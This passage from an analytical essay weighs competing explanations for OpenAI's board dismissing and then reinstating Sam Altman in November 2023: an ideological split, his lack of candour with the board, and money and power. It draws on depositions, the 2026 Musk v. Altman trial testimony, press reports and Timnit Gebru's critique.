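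The main evidence was a quarrel over an academic paper, co-written by Toner, that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), Altman confronted Toner about the paper and allegedly tried to force her off the board. Reuters also reported a rumour that a research advance called Q*, a system able to do basic mathematics, had played a part, but other sources soon cast doubt on the rumour. Columbia Journalism Review concluded that those who wanted faster AI research "appear to have won the day".

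Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, was more careful. He noted Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism and repeated The Atlantic's stories that Sutskever had led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned a wooden effigy of an AI with the wrong goals. But he admitted it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis.

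This account was a reasonable guess from what outsiders knew that week. But it leaves out D'Angelo, who had no clear tie to effective altruism, and it makes the directors sound like a faction, which Sutskever's later evidence suggests they were not. In a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) on 1 October 2025, he said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023. He also said he had thought Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and had at one point supported removing her (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

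Torres attacked the same account soon after Altman's return, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres granted that the two camps disagree about AGI's dangers, about regulation and about what to maximise: longtermists want as much value in the universe as possible, while e/acc's founder wants civilisation to use ever more energy. But Torres called their disagreement a "family dispute" and, on an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, put the camps an inch apart and AI ethics, Gebru's field, about three feet away.

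Two of Torres's examples come from OpenAI. Altman had called for regulation of AGI projects, which committed accelerationists oppose, so Torres thought he still partly belonged to the AI safety camp. Shear, the interim chief executive, is hard to place in the press account because he called himself a "doomer" but also "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI.

Torres therefore applied the idea of a family quarrel directly to OpenAI, which Gebru is not known to have done. Gebru had suggested that the acronym might need to include e/acc, but Torres thinks this is unnecessary because e/acc is already a variant of the bundle. Torres also distinguishes longtermists from the many effective altruists who work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI. Gebru's looser remarks about the movement tend to blur this distinction.

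Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, criticised both camps for another reason. She thinks their philosophies are a veneer over greed and inflated egos, and that they help wealthy people justify choices after the fact more than they influence important decisions. She names Gebru among the researchers people should listen to instead. But Gebru thinks the ideology drives the race to build AGI, which makes its history worth tracing. If White is right, that history explains much less about the race.

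White's examples are Bankman-Fried, a £15 million manor that effective altruists bought for conferences, and Andreessen's three houses in Malibu. These illustrate her point about rich men with convenient beliefs, but they don't fit Toner and McCauley, who had no shares in OpenAI and lost their board seats.

A column in Prospect combined the press account with Gebru's. It explained the crisis as a debate between doomers and accelerationists, then used TESCREAL as the name for the ideas behind both. It also mentioned that Andreessen, one of Gebru's targets, had taken to calling himself a "TESCREAList".

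### Candour and oversight

OpenAI's managers rejected the ideological explanation the day after the dismissal. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. In December the Washington Post reported, in the article Gebru shared, that senior employees had complained to the directors about Altman's behaviour.

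Toner gave a fuller explanation in May 2024. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Each time, she said, Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation, until all four concluded that they could not believe him. She denied that a technical advance had frightened them. She also explained the quarrel over her paper differently, saying that the directors were already discussing his removal and that he further damaged their trust by lying to other directors to get rid of her.

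By then WilmerHale had finished its review, after reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board had lost trust in Altman and he in it, that the board's announcement of 17 November had stated its reasons accurately, and that the decision to dismiss him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This directly contradicts the press account. The lawyers criticised the directors for acting in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, but accepted that they had the authority to dismiss him.

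OpenAI never published the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The new board, chaired by Taylor, also oversaw the review. McCauley later testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's independence.

Two books added detail in 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from one of them, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to the then unreleased GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were surprised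 to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he gained nothing from it. Hao returned to the crisis in the other book, *Empire of AI*, where she kept the division between "doomers" and "boomers" but also gave much attention to Sutskever's and Murati's complaints about Altman's conduct.

Sutskever's deposition is the most useful primary document. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo at their request, and he opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

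Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several members left. The quarrel over Toner's paper began only in October 2023, so it can't have been his original reason.

Sutskever's evidence also shows how poorly the directors had prepared. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Without checking them, Sutskever repeated her second-hand claims about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. He didn't speak to the employees the memo named as witnesses, and he knew of no director who had. He now says the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

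The main witnesses in the trial that opened in spring 2026 broadly agreed. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner described a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which others had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Their agreement is strong evidence of what the directors believed, but weaker evidence that each accusation was true, because so much of the material came from Murati.

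Altman denied the charge. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict did not settle the matter, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, without reaching the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

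The testimony does complicate WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, reproduces an exchange in which a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she confirmed that each had contributed to the decision. Four of them involved safety oversight:

- the failure to add an AI safety expert to the board, which she blamed partly on Altman's delays
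- his statement about the three GPT-4 enhancements
- his silence about the test in India
- his claim that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a safety review

The lawyer chose the list, and Sutskever conceded that he never knew whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review. But the exchange suggests how both findings can be right. The directors had decided that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, not that a particular product was dangerous, and McCauley expected the stakes to get "a lot higher". Sutskever made the same connection at the trial, where he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE.

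The account based on candour therefore best explains Altman's dismissal, but it explains little about his return. Even if the directors had good reason to distrust him, it is still unclear why almost the whole staff wanted him back.

### Money and power

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, commented on 19 November, before the crisis was over. He wrote that a board with no financial interest was supposed to look out for humanity, but employees and investors with one "quickly set to work to push out the board". Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*, pairs this with an analysis by Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, who called OpenAI's structure "a time bomb" because the company depended so heavily on Microsoft.

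The court record shows how much money was involved. In a filing quoted by Heath, Musk's lawyers said the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft 49 percent of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2 percent until outside investors had received as much as $261 billion. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the staff, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Microsoft had also agreed to match their pay, according to The Spectator's *‘OpenAI is likely to fail now’* (2023). So employees who stood to make a fortune from the planned share sale could threaten to resign without expecting to lose all of it.

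Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had made contingency plans to hire Altman and the staff, according to ABC7 News. Even by his account, those plans gave the staff more leverage.

Money doesn't explain everyone's behaviour, though. Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested shares, but he testified that he wasn't worried about losing them. He said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. His account of his own motives deserves some caution, especially as he still has a financial interest in the company. The directors also gave employees little reason to support them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the board that the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Meanwhile,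 McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". Someone who heard only Altman's side could have signed the letter out of loyalty.

The struggle for control began long before that weekend. The directors had argued for more than a year about who should fill the empty seats, according to a press report that Willison (2023) discussed. Toner testified that Altman contributed to a deadlock over adding a safety expert and generally preferred candidates with commercial start-up backgrounds. In April 2023, Altman also suggested that D'Angelo leave, citing a conflict of interest. Brockman instead said that communication inside the company was difficult because D'Angelo was both a customer and a director. Toner thought they were looking for an excuse because he had become a more active director.

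The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison quoted that November, worked out that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board, enough to appoint one ally and then more. The board had six directors, so this holds if Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman, giving them three of the remaining five votes. Marcus, in *Not consistently candid*, likewise thought the affair looked more like a coup by Altman against the board than the reverse. Neither writer could know Altman's intentions, but the directors had a reason to act quickly if they feared they were about to lose their majority.

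The safety candidates OpenAI had considered before the dismissal included Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 to work on safety oversight.

### Which accounts compete?

| Account | Why did the board dismiss Altman? | Why did he come back? | Why did so few people have such power? |
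|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists against accelerationists | He was moving too fast | The accelerationists were stronger | No answer |
| Candour and oversight | The directors no longer believed him | The board acted hastily and did not explain itself | OpenAI's rules gave a small board control |
| Money and power | Both sides wanted control of the board | Staff could leave for Microsoft | OpenAI depended on one backer |
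| Gebru (inferred from her wider argument) | No specific answer | No specific answer | A small, rich movement took it upon itself to build AGI for everyone |

The press and candour accounts give competing reasons for the dismissal, and the sworn evidence favours the candour account. The money account mostly helps explain why the directors failed, since their opponents had money and job offers to use against them. Directors without shares had no financial reason to remove Altman. Gebru's reading is compatible with both, because the evidence about Altman's honesty doesn't show where the ambition to build AGI came from.

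Gebru had described people who were alarmed by one AGI company and turned to another, and one episode in Sutskever's deposition fits that description. He said that the weekend after Altman was dismissed, the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about it, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner being the most in favor. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

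Sutskever also confirmed the most surprising claim in the staff's letter. He testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it even more directly than that. Still, her willingness to consider Anthropic suggests that she objected more to how OpenAI was pursuing AGI, and to who was in charge, than to the pursuit of AGI itself.

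Altman testified that he and the other founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI. Sutskever now expects that whoever controls it will probably be good at using power, and he compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians. But voters choose politicians, and nobody outside OpenAI and its business partners had any say in November 2023. Gebru asks why a few people should have had that power, while the accounts based on candour and money explain how they used it that week.

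Toner and McCauley, the effective altruists her critics most like to cite, have come to share Gebru's view of self-regulation. In May 2024, having served on OpenAI's board, they wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Gebru had reached much the same conclusion at Google in 2020. Chapman and Pigman (2023) report in *AI doomsayers blamed in OpenAI's undoing* that Marcus said during the crisis that companies could not be trusted to regulate AI when their own governance was so conflicted.
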